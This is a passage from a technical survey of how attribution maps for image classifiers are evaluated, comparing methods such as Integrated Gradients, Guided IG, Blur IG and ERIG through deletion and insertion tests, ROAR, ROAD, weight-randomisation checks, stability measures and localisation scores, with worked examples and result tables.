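Another way to get regions is to compute attributions in a late layer of the network, where each position covers a large part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map in the layer, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and discards negative values. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) argues that the gradient at the photograph alone underestimates how much the output depends on a feature, and replaces it with gradients collected along a path.

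*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) explains that the method in effect averages the Grad-CAM maps of images between baseline and target. This reduces the dependence on one saturated point, but it doesn't divide up the change in score. For example, if a layer has a single activation a that rises evenly from 0 to 1, and the score is f = a², then the slope is 2a. Each image's map has the value 2a × a, which averages ⅔ although the score rises by 1. To get 1, one has to multiply each slope by the activation's change from one image to the next and add the results, as a path integral does with pixels. Even then, discarding negative values would break completeness.

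*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) also interpolates the representations inside the network and accumulates them together with their gradients. Nested integrals take a lot of computation, since two levels with ten points each need 100 gradients.

The layer's grid limits the detail, however many points the path has. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined three networks whose last feature map is 7 × 7. Enlarging it to 224 × 224 turns each cell into a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and the square edges in the Grad-CAM maps coincide with the cell boundaries. A block that covers both a dog's ear and the wall behind it therefore can't show which of them was the evidence.

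### Patch patterns in vision transformers

Vision transformers first cut the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and convert each into a list of numbers called a token. Maps from the last layer therefore start as a 14 × 14 grid for a 224 × 224 image. Gradient maps have a value for every pixel, but they often show the patches too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two ResNets with the transformer ViT-B/16, and only the transformer's maps had a consistent patchwise structure. The paper attributes this to the patch step, which the gradient passes through on its way back to the pixels.

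The patch step alone doesn't force pixels within a patch to have equal scores, because each pixel has its own weights. ViT-B/16 turns the 768 colour values of a patch into a token of 768 numbers, so the gradient can still contain fine detail. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) also blame attention, which mixes information between tokens.

The attribution method DAVE treats each layer as multiplying its input by a matrix that depends on that input. The layer's gradient then has two parts, one from the matrix and one from the change in the matrix as the input changes. DAVE drops the second part. For f = x × x, with the first x as the "matrix", the slope at x = 2 is 4, and DAVE would keep 2 of it. DAVE then averages over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. Its maps have fewer grid patterns than IG's and point to the object more often.

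Wróbel and colleagues consider the grid uninformative because it changes little between images. But a transformer may respond differently to a pixel depending on where the patch boundaries fall. If so, the grid correctly describes the classifier's sensitivity to this photograph, and the average over rotated copies describes its typical behaviour on similar photographs.

Transformer maps are also hard to compare because studies often leave out how they made them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found incomplete reports of which tokens a method uses and how it combines attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism. Suppose two heads give a patch attention values of 0.8 and 0.2, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying each head's attention by its gradient, then averaging the results, gives the patch a score of 0.3. Averaging first gives an attention of 0.5 and a gradient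 of 0, so their product is 0 and the patch disappears from the map.

### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

The argument for cleaning is that speckle is an error, so a map with less of it must be closer to the truth. Smilkov and colleagues were more careful. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, and they judged their own maps by eye. The 2026 deletion tests by Schut and colleagues show that smoother-looking methods can rank pixels better or worse (lower is better):

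| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| XRAI | 0.377 | 0.158 | 0.388 |
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| MMBS with SmoothGrad | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Random ranking | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

SmoothGrad clearly improves IG's ranking but slightly worsens MMBS's. XRAI does worse than IG on all three networks and is barely better than random on ResNet50. A deletion test may be unfair to region-based methods, since removing one compact block can leave the rest of the dog intact, while removing scattered pixels damages all of it. Still, the results show that cleaner maps aren't always more faithful.

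Better evidence would start with a control, because XRAI takes its outlines from the photograph, and random pixel scores would also produce neat, object-shaped regions, in an arbitrary order. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels, but they showed only the pixel-level IG maps and inferred that XRAI would also depend on the network. Their comparison supports the order of the regions but not their shapes. Anyone who proposes a cleaning step could also apply it to random scores and to maps from an untrained network, and count only the improvement beyond those results.

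One can also directly test the claim that speckle is an error. To do this, one can alter only the pixels that the cleaning removed from the map, starting with those that had positive attributions so that opposite effects don't cancel, and compare the change in score with the change from altering the same number of random pixels in the same area. If the score falls much further for the removed pixels, the cleaned map leaves out evidence that the classifier uses.

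## Tests that remove or restore ranked pixels

Most papers compare attribution methods by replacing pixels in the order an attribution map ranks them and recording how the classifier's output changes. The tester must choose what replaces a pixel, whether negative attributions count as important, and what to plot. Three comparisons from 2026 differ in these choices, and two of them rank IG, Guided IG and Blur IG in opposite orders on ImageNet.

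### Insertion, deletion and their difference

The area under a deletion or insertion curve is the average score along it. Suppose that replacing four equal batches of pixels, highest-ranked first, lowers the dog probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Averaging the probabilities before and after each step, then averaging the four results, gives a deletion area of 0.32. If restoring the same batches in the same order raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9, the insertion area is 0.61.

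A low deletion area means the classifier needs the top-ranked pixels, and a high insertion area means those pixels are enough by themselves. The two scores can conflict when evidence is redundant. If either ear is enough to identify the dog, a map that ranks one ear first and the other last does well on insertion and badly on deletion.

In the example, insertion minus deletion is 0.29. Kim and colleagues use this difference as their main score because it cancels biases that come from altering the image. For instance, if a classifier stays confident about half-replaced pictures, both areas rise, but the difference stays the same if they rise equally. The difference also depends on the classifier's confidence. If a photograph's probability never exceeds 0.5, the difference can't either, so scores from two networks aren't directly comparable.

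A strange-looking picture can fool both curves, because scattered holes may lower the score even if the removed pixels carried no evidence.

### Magnitude and sign

Only the order of the pixels affects these curves. Attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produce the same curves as 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, although the second map gives the first pixel nearly all the credit. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this limit for all three of their ranking tests, and their results illustrate it. On ResNet101, IDGI and their own method, ERIG, had almost the same areas under the insertion curve (0.492 and 0.489) and the deletion curve (0.321 and 0.327). But IDGI scored only 0.02 for overlap between the highlighted area and the labelled object, on a scale from 0 to 1, while ERIG scored 0.16. IDGI puts most of its attribution on a few pixels, so nearly all the others fall below the cut-off for "highlighted".

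Ranking by absolute value also discards the sign. Suppose a linear score is 0.5 at both the target and the baseline, and its three pixels have correct attributions of +0.3, −0.4 and +0.1. Ranking by magnitude removes the second pixel first, so the score runs 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, for a deletion area of 0.67. If the pixels are ranked by signed value instead, the score runs 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, for an area of 0.27. The map is correct in both cases, but ranking by magnitude makes it look poor.

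Murphy and Shrestha tested both kinds of ranking on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. One version ranks pixels by magnitude. The other sets negative attributions to zero first, so that only evidence for the class counts. These are the results on ResNet-50, with insertion minus deletion in the first two columns:

| Method | By magnitude | Positive evidence only | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
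| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| IDG | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 |
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

(Sensitivity-n is a separate test, described below.)

When pixels are ranked by magnitude, Blur IG scores highest, but its lead over Reveal-IG is well within the margin of error of about 0.008. With positive evidence only, Reveal-IG scores much higher than the other methods and Blur IG is fifth. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Reveal-IG scores highest in both columns, with 0.377 to Blur IG's 0.366 by magnitude and 0.495 to 0.269 for positive evidence.

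Murphy and Shrestha conclude that Reveal-IG's main advantage is that its signs separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. The numbers support this, but the second column disadvantages SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, because their signs show the effect of brightening a pixel, not whether the pixel supports the class.

### The replacement image is a baseline too

Replacing pixels one batch at a time traces a path from the target to the replacement image, as described in the discussion of ablation paths. The replacement image is therefore the ranking test's baseline, and the test can favour attribution methods that use the same baseline.

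The beetle classifier from the discussion of baselines shows this clearly. Its score is f = l − b, with a beetle pixel at b = 0 and a leaf pixel at l = 0.9. IG ranks the leaf first with a black baseline and the beetle first with a white one. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked pixel, which should lower the score as much as possible:

| Replacement | Score after replacing the leaf | Score after replacing the beetle | Baseline that does better |
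|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.9 | Black |
| White | 1 | −0.1 | White |

Each version of the test prefers the map that shares its colour, and neither result says which map is right in general.

The same overlap occurs in published comparisons. Murphy and Shrestha replace pixels with a copy of the photograph blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and they start Blur IG's path from the same blur. The software's default of 50 did worse on every metric they report. One of those metrics, the share of positive attribution inside the labelled object, involves no replacement, so the shared blur can't be the only reason 10 works better. But it may still give Blur IG an advantage over IG, Guided IG and IDG, whose paths start from a uniform image.

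Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines for ERIG on two networks, ResNet101 and the transformer EVA-02. Switching from a black baseline to a blurred copy of the image worsened the insertion and deletion scores on both networks. It improved the score on the accuracy information curve, a test that starts from a blurred picture, from 0.891 to 0.911 on EVA-02 and from 0.661 to 0.672 on ResNet101. This improvement would be expected if it helps for the baseline and the test to replace pixels in the same way. But a plain white baseline raised the ResNet101 score further, to 0.688, so something else must also matter.

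The baseline can also decide which method wins. Kim and colleagues scored three methods with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18, again by insertion minus deletion:

| Method | Black | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided IG ranks first with the mean image and last with the blurred copy. Changing the baseline nearly doubles IG's score, a larger gain than IG would get from switching to Guided IG's path with a black baseline.

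### Accuracy information curves

The accuracy information curve (AIC) is the part of XRAI's evaluation that tracks the classifier's accuracy as a blurred photograph is sharpened in order of attribution. Myana and colleagues measure the information in the partly restored picture by its structural similarity to the original photograph instead of by compressed file size. An attribution map scores well if the classifier recovers its accuracy while the pictures still contain little of their original detail.

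This corrects one oddity of insertion curves, which count every pixel equally even if restoring it barely changes the picture. But a map could now rank a whole clear sky first with almost no penalty, because the sky looks almost the same before and after blurring. Accuracy is also all-or-nothing for each photograph, so the curve doesn't change if a dog's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while "dog" remains the top class.

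Whether Guided IG beats IG can depend on which of the two tests is used. In Myana and colleagues' comparison, Guided IG had a lower AIC score than IG on all six ImageNet networks, but it beat IG on insertion on two of them. Singhi and Kumari's rerun showed a similar pattern. The pattern may be specific to ImageNet, since Myana and colleagues found Guided IG ahead on AIC for four of five networks on pet photographs.

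### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n uses the values in the map as well as their order. The tester picks many random sets of n pixels, replaces each set in turn, and compares the change in the score with the sum of the set's attributions. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if the two are equal for every set of n pixels. When n is the total number of pixels and the tester replaces them with the method's own baseline, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness.

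No map can satisfy the property for every n if pixels interact. For f = x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, replacing either input alone lowers the score by 1, so for n = 1 both attributions must be 1. Replacing both inputs also lowers the score by 1, so for n = 2 the attributions must sum to 1. IG's attributions of ½ and ½ meet only the second requirement.

Testers therefore report a correlation instead of checking for equality. The correlation is higher when the attributions have the correct signs and relative sizes, but it doesn't depend on their units, so multiplying every attribution by 10 has no effect. Adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution also has no effect if all the pixel sets are the same size.

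The last column of the ResNet-50 table shows these correlations. Reveal-IG's 0.080 is more than twice Guided IG's 0.036, and the results on ViT-B/16 are almost identical, 0.081 and 0.034. The test can therefore separate methods on average. But a correlation of 0.08 means that the summed attributions account for less than 1% of the variation in how the score changes, so even the best map is nearly useless for predicting the effect of removing a particular random set. One probable reason is that random sets scatter their pixels over the whole photograph. Each set then contains a similar mix of object and background, and the score changes mostly because of the general damage to the image.

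### ROAR: remove the pixels and retrain

A fall in the score might only mean that the classifier has never seen pictures with holes. Sara Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to rule this out. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels in each image, say 50%, with the mean colour.
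3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares.

The new network has learned to ignore mean-coloured pixels. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels held information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones, which is evidence in favour of the map.

Because ROAR trains a new network on the altered images, it tests what a network could still learn rather than what the original classifier used. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark. A correct map highlights the watermark, so ROAR removes the watermark from the images. The new network then learns to recognise the horses themselves and reaches high accuracy, which gives the correct map a bad score.

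The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map covers birds precisely, each altered picture has a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by that outline. Accuracy then stays high even though the map marked the right pixels for removal. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, because every method needs a new network for every share of removed pixels. Testing ten methods at five shares would take 50 training runs.

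In the original experiments, on several large image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient or IG lowered the new network's accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Only certain methods that average over noisy copies of the image, such as a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, did better than random. The results also showed that photographs contain a lot of redundant information. On ImageNet, a network trained with a random 90% of the pixels replaced still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on intact photographs.

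Kim and colleagues ran ROAR in 2026 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Of the methods they compared, Spectral IG lowered accuracy the most, to about 30% with half the pixels removed, where guessing would give 10%. This is evidence that Spectral IG ranks pixels better than its competitors do on small pictures. It doesn't overturn the 2019 finding about IG, because the compared methods don't include a random ranking and the pictures have far fewer redundant pixels than ImageNet photographs.

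### ROAD: fill the holes less visibly

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to reduce the leak without retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the outline of the removed area is harder to see. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels first in one run and the lowest-ranked first in another. A good map gives a low score in the first run and a high score in the second, and the result is the difference between the two scores.

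ROAD's filling can favour compact regions over speckled maps, even if the classifier uses the speckles. If a map's top pixels are isolated dots, each dot has intact neighbours, and their average may restore nearly the original value. For example, a pixel of 0.80 among neighbours of 0.79 hardly changes. If the top pixels form a block, the filling smooths over the whole block and destroys its detail.

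Kim and colleagues ran ROAD on ImageNet with the same networks as their insertion and deletion tests, so one can see how much the test changes the order:

| Method | ResNet18, insertion − deletion | ResNet18, ROAD gap | VGG16, insertion − deletion | VGG16, ROAD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.267 | 0.374 | 0.301 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.252 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.120 | 0.281 | 0.105 |
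| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.196 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.240 | 0.207 |

Spectral IG and Blur IG remain the top two methods on both networks. SAMP drops from third of these five methods to last, which fits the earlier suspicion that its path imitates insertion and deletion tests. Guided IG's lead over IG shrinks on ResNet18 and disappears on VGG16.

SAMP and Guided IG do less well when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. When ROAD removes the top pixels first on VGG16, Guided IG scores 0.025 and IG scores 0.049, so removing pixels in Guided IG's order hurts the classifier sooner. When ROAD removes the bottom pixels first, where higher is better, Guided IG scores 0.220 and IG scores 0.256. Guided IG's lowest ranks therefore seem to contain more pixels that the classifier needs. This fits the earlier example in which Guided IG gave an important pixel no credit.

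### Three comparisons and a reversal

Each of the three 2026 papers reports its own method at or near the top, and none tests the others' methods. Kim and colleagues compared Spectral IG with nine methods on three datasets and three networks. Spectral IG had the best insertion-minus-deletion score in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both with ResNet18, Blur IG scored higher on pets, and SAMP and Blur IG scored higher on flowers. Murphy and Shrestha's results for two networks place Reveal-IG first or second in every column. Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with five methods on six ImageNet networks, and it came first or second on insertion, deletion and AIC for all six. But its average lead was only 0.44%, and it trailed IDGI by 0.40% on pet photographs, so these tests don't clearly show whether ERIG or IDGI is better.

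IG, Guided IG and Blur IG appear in all three papers, and here the results conflict:

| Method | ResNet18 insertion (Kim and colleagues) | ResNet18 deletion | ResNet101 insertion (Myana and colleagues) | ResNet101 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
| Guided IG | 0.314 | 0.064 | 0.381 | 0.577 |
| Blur IG | 0.350 | 0.038 | 0.310 | 0.430 |

The order is exactly reversed on insertion. On deletion, where lower is better, IG goes from worst to best. Murphy and Shrestha's ResNet-50 results match Kim and colleagues' finding that both variants beat IG.

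The two papers' results also conflict on other networks. Guided IG has a better deletion area than IG on all three ImageNet networks that Kim and colleagues tested, but a worse one on all six that Myana and colleagues tested. On pet photographs, Blur IG has a better insertion area than IG on all three networks in one paper, but a worse one on all five in the other.

### What could explain the reversal

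The ranking of methods depends partly on the network. In Myana and colleagues' table, where the code and the test stay the same, IG has the best insertion score of the three methods on three networks, Guided IG on two and Blur IG on one. Guided IG scores 0.356 to IG's 0.169 on MobileNetV4, but 0.598 to IG's 0.644 on the transformer DeiT3.

But earlier papers rank the methods differently on the same architectures. In Walker and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet101, Guided IG beat IG on both insertion and deletion. On InceptionV3, the 2023 paper that introduced IDGI reports insertion scores of 0.305 for Blur IG and 0.348 for IG, while Kim and colleagues report 0.396 for Blur IG and 0.307 for IG. These differences make it less likely that the choice of architecture is the whole explanation. The network could still play a part, because two networks with the same architecture can have different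 trained weights.

The deletion tests probably differ too. IG's deletion area on ResNet101 was 0.181 in Walker and colleagues' comparison and 0.388 in Myana and colleagues'. Myana and colleagues describe removing pixels, but they take their test from Iterative Removal of Features, a metric that originally removes whole segments. Neither 2026 paper specifies the replacement image when describing insertion and deletion. The choice of image could matter a great deal, since the order of Guided IG and IG on VGG16 reverses when Kim and colleagues switch to ROAD.

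The handling of signs is a weaker candidate explanation. In Murphy and Shrestha's experiment, ignoring negative evidence reduced Blur IG's lead over IG on ResNet-50 from 0.119 to 0.009 and Guided IG's from 0.053 to 0.028. On both networks, the leads shrank but didn't reverse. Neither of the conflicting papers specifies whether pixels were ranked by signed or absolute value, though, so signs could contribute alongside another factor.

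Settings and software add further uncertainty. Kim and colleagues set Blur IG's maximum blur to 35 pixels. Myana and colleagues don't report a maximum blur, and they say that all their path methods start from a black image, which can't be true of ordinary Blur IG. Guided IG's sensitivity to hardware could add to the difference.

The two papers may also explain different scores. Kim and colleagues explain the probability, while Myana and colleagues describe f only as a neural network with one output. When Kim and colleagues switched Spectral IG to the logit, its average insertion minus deletion fell from 0.405 to 0.276, below IG's average of 0.288 with probabilities. They say that the order of the methods didn't change. That could be true only if they also reran the other methods with logits, but they report no such scores.

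The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the two papers differ in several of these respects at once. Both teams have released their code, so someone could compute one set of maps for one network and score those same maps with both tests. If the order still reversed, the tests would be the cause; otherwise, it would be the networks or how each team computed its maps.

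## Stability, dependence on the model, and known answers

An attribution map can rank pixels well and still fail in ways that insertion and deletion don't measure. It might look much the same for an untrained network, or change completely when the photograph changes too slightly to see. It might also differ from the correct answer in the rare cases where that answer is known.

### Randomising the weights

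Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a control for the first problem. One computes a map for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random ones, and computes the map again. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't describe that learning.

They randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps all the others. They compared the maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it on both the signed and the absolute values, and also used two measures of visual structure.

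The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed even when the whole network was randomized. Its maps also look very much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

IG's attributions for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and their absolute values remained correlated with those from the trained model. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

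In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network is no more accurate than chance on new images. Its IG maps of handwritten digits differed mainly in sign from those of a network trained on the true labels, and the digit was still easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

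### Why the outline survives

The digit's outline remains visible because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's change from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get zero attribution for every network, trained or random. Handwritten digits are white on black, so every network's IG map is blank outside the digit.

Take a picture with two black background pixels and four white stroke pixels of brightness 1:

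| Pixel | IG, trained network | IG, random network |
|---|---|---|
| Background (both pixels) | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stroke 2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Stroke 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stroke 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.06 for signed values and 0.94 for absolute values. Much of the agreement in absolute values comes from the two background pixels, which are at the bottom of both rankings because they are black.

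IG still depends on the weights. The attributions sum to 0.7 for the trained network and 0.1 for the random one. By completeness, these sums equal the rises in the networks' scores, so both maps are correct accounts. But someone who sees only a picture of absolute values can't tell them apart. Adebayo and colleagues scale every map to the same range before displaying it, which also hides the difference between 0.7 and 0.1. A signed map is therefore safer to display, and a map from a randomised copy of the network takes little compute to produce for comparison.

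### Does the check measure the right thing?

Later work mostly confirms that IG responds to the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to randomisation. For IG on an Inception network, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was randomised, and it stayed there. But the paper notes that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the added noise rather than the loss of what the network had learned.

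*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more serious objection: the check's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the object because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be weak evidence against the method.

The proposed fix is to build images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and to train one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network, and both maps should differ from that of a random network. This also removes IG's advantage on digits, because two equally bright objects on black get the same brightness factor, so only the slopes can favour one of them. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label.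 Guided backpropagation therefore passed, although it had failed most clearly in 2018, and according to the paper, these checks give no reason to prefer either method.

Researchers still use the original version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomisation to a new transformer, found low rank correlations, and inferred that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The check doesn't support that inference. Passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for a faithful map but far from sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and output noise would also pass.

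### Invisible changes to the photograph

A map should presumably not change much when the photograph and the prediction don't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that it can. They looked for a small change δ to the image x that solves

maximise D(A(x), A(x + δ)), with every |δᵢ| at most ε and the predicted class unchanged

where A is the attribution map and D measures how much two maps differ. Their attack takes up to 300 small steps in the direction that increases D, trims any change larger than ε, and returns the most different map that still goes with the original prediction.

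They used three versions of D. One reduces the attribution of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third pushes attribution into a region the attacker picks. Random changes of the same size served as a control. They tested the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and computed IG with 100 steps from a mean-colour baseline.

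In Ghorbani and colleagues' example for IG, no colour value changed by more than 8 units, about 3% of the range if values run from 0 to 255. The label stayed the same, but the map moved to features that people wouldn't consider relevant. They point out that this could matter to a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Their explanation is that a deep network is roughly linear within each of many small regions, and the gradient can turn sharply at the border between two of them. Averaging along a path doesn't necessarily help, because the whole path moves with the target. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with a black baseline:

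| Target | Score | IG of x₁ | IG of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.49, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Changing each pixel by 0.01 leaves the score the same but moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. IG isn't making an error, because the score is the brighter pixel's value and the other pixel is now the brighter one. A method that gave both pixels 0.25 in both rows would be more stable, but its map wouldn't show this change.

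So some of the instability comes from the classifier. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) supports this by finding that classifiers that are harder to fool have gradient maps that look more like the image. A user who needs stable explanations may do better to change the classifier than the attribution method, although training for robustness also lowers accuracy. A map that looks more like the image isn't necessarily more faithful, as the edge detector shows.

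### How ERIG measured on stability

ERIG spreads each change in score over the pixels with a softmax, which is meant to make its maps stable. Myana and colleagues report that it is on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, with averages of about 55 times on ImageNet photographs and 38 times on pet photographs. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they drew 50 random changes, with no value changing by more than 0.1, and kept the worst result. They tested six networks this way on ImageNet, and five more on the pet photographs.

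These averages combine three measures. The first is the length of the change in the map (the square root of the summed squares). The second divides this by the length of the change in the image. The third compares relative changes, so a value of 2 means that a 1% change in the image changes the map by up to 2%. These are results for the first and third measures, where lower is more stable:

| Method | ResNet101, length of change | ResNet101, relative change | ViT-Base, length of change | ViT-Base, relative change |
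|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 | 0.217 | 20.3 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.065 | 7.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.009 | 15.9 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

The large factors come from the first two measures, which depend on the units of the map. Dividing every attribution by 100 would make any method score as 100 times as stable on both. On the relative measure, ERIG's lead over the next-best method ranges from 1.4 times on ViT-Base to 13 times on DeiT3, which is still a clear lead on most networks but much smaller than 47 times. On pet photographs with a ViT-B, ERIG had the worst relative stability of the six methods, 26.0 against 9.9 for Blur IG.

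Myana and colleagues also measure the noise in a single map, using a filter that responds to erratic differences between neighbouring pixels, and propose this noise score as a low-compute substitute for stability tests. ERIG scores best on every network. Across methods and networks, the noise score has a rank correlation of over 0.9 with the two stability measures that depend on units, but only about 0.5 with the relative measure. Without ERIG, the correlation with the relative measure falls to about 0.2. The noise score also depends on units, so its high correlation with the first two measures may partly reflect the size of the attributions.

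### What a constant map would score

A map that is the same for every photograph is perfectly stable but useless, and it violates completeness. A map that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all the values satisfies completeness and is almost as stable. With 150,528 values, the length of the change in this map is only 1/388 of the change in score. If random noise altered the score by 0.05, that length would be 0.00013, which is similar to ERIG's 0.00009 on ResNet101. For a given change in score, no complete method with a fixed baseline can be more stable than equal division. An extremely low value on this measure is therefore at least as much a reason to doubt a method as to recommend it.

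The relative measure doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a four-pixel map changes from (0.1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0, 0), a relative change of 141%. If a method adds 1 to every pixel in both maps, the relative change falls to 7%, even though the top pixel still changes from the first to the second. ERIG gives every value some credit at every step, including values with no effect, so this kind of even background could account for part of its lead. The published numbers don't show how much.

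ERIG's maps aren't constant, because a constant map has no ranking and ERIG's rankings are about as good as IDGI's. The maps changed much more under noise at temperatures below 3, and stability levelled off above 3. Ranking and localisation are best at intermediate temperatures, so 3 is a reasonable compromise.

They also ran an attack like Ghorbani and colleagues', with 100 steps from each of three random starts. They tested only IG, IDGI and ERIG, because the attack needs a map that changes smoothly with the image and takes little compute to differentiate. On the relative measure, ERIG beat the better of the other two by a factor of about 4 to 63. But on ResNet101 and ViT-Base, the attack changed ERIG's maps slightly less, in relative terms, than random noise had (1.03 against 1.07, and 4.4 against 4.9). A deliberate attack should change the maps more than noise does, so this one probably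 didn't find ERIG's worst cases.

Comparing rankings would avoid most of these problems. Ghorbani and colleagues count how many of the top 1,000 pixels remain in the top 1,000 after the change, and this count stays the same if a map is rescaled or a constant is added to it. Even so, the max example shows that rankings can't always stay stable, because a faithful map has to change when the classifier starts relying on something else.

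### Does the map land on the object?

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline that people have drawn around an object, such as a dog. They are popular because the object's location is known, but they assume, without testing it, that the classifier uses the object.

Suppose a classifier takes 70% of its evidence for "cow" from the grass and the rest from the cow. A correct map puts 30% of its attribution on the cow, while a map that hides the problem puts 100% there. The second map scores higher on a test that measures how much attribution falls on the object. In a real case, an X-ray classifier could diagnose COVID-19 from printed characters, so a correct map would put attribution outside the patient's lungs.

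With that caveat, these are the overlaps that Myana and colleagues found on ResNet101. They turned each map into a highlighted area at 19 different cut-offs, divided the part shared with the object's outline by the combined area of the two, and averaged the results:

| Method | Overlap with the object | Correctly labelled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.021 | 0.632 |
| Guided IG | 0.045 | 0.629 |
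| Blur IG | 0.064 | 0.639 |
| IG | 0.078 | 0.640 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.650 |
| ERIG | 0.162 | 0.658 |
| ERIG with gradient signs | 0.251 | 0.524 |

ERIG beat the next-best existing method by about 28% on average across the six ImageNet networks and by 20% on pets. Its overlap here is twice that of IG.

Highlighting the whole picture would give an overlap of about 0.37, more than any method in the table. This estimate comes from IDGI, which highlighted almost nothing yet labelled 63% of the pixels correctly, so about 63% of a typical picture must be background. Maps that cover a large area therefore tend to get a higher overlap, whether or not they find the object. The signed version of ERIG fits this pattern, because its overlap rose while its share of correctly labelled pixels fell, so it must have highlighted much more background as well as more of the object.

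Murphy and Shrestha avoid cut-offs by measuring what share of the positive attribution lies inside the object's outline. On ResNet-50, the share was 0.488 for the plain gradient, 0.505 for Expected Gradients, 0.518 for IG and 0.567 for SmoothGrad. These figures should be compared with the fraction of the image that the object covers, which is what an evenly spread map would score. Murphy and Shrestha sensibly treat this as a test of alignment with the object, separate from their tests of faithfulness.

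### Birds made of known parts

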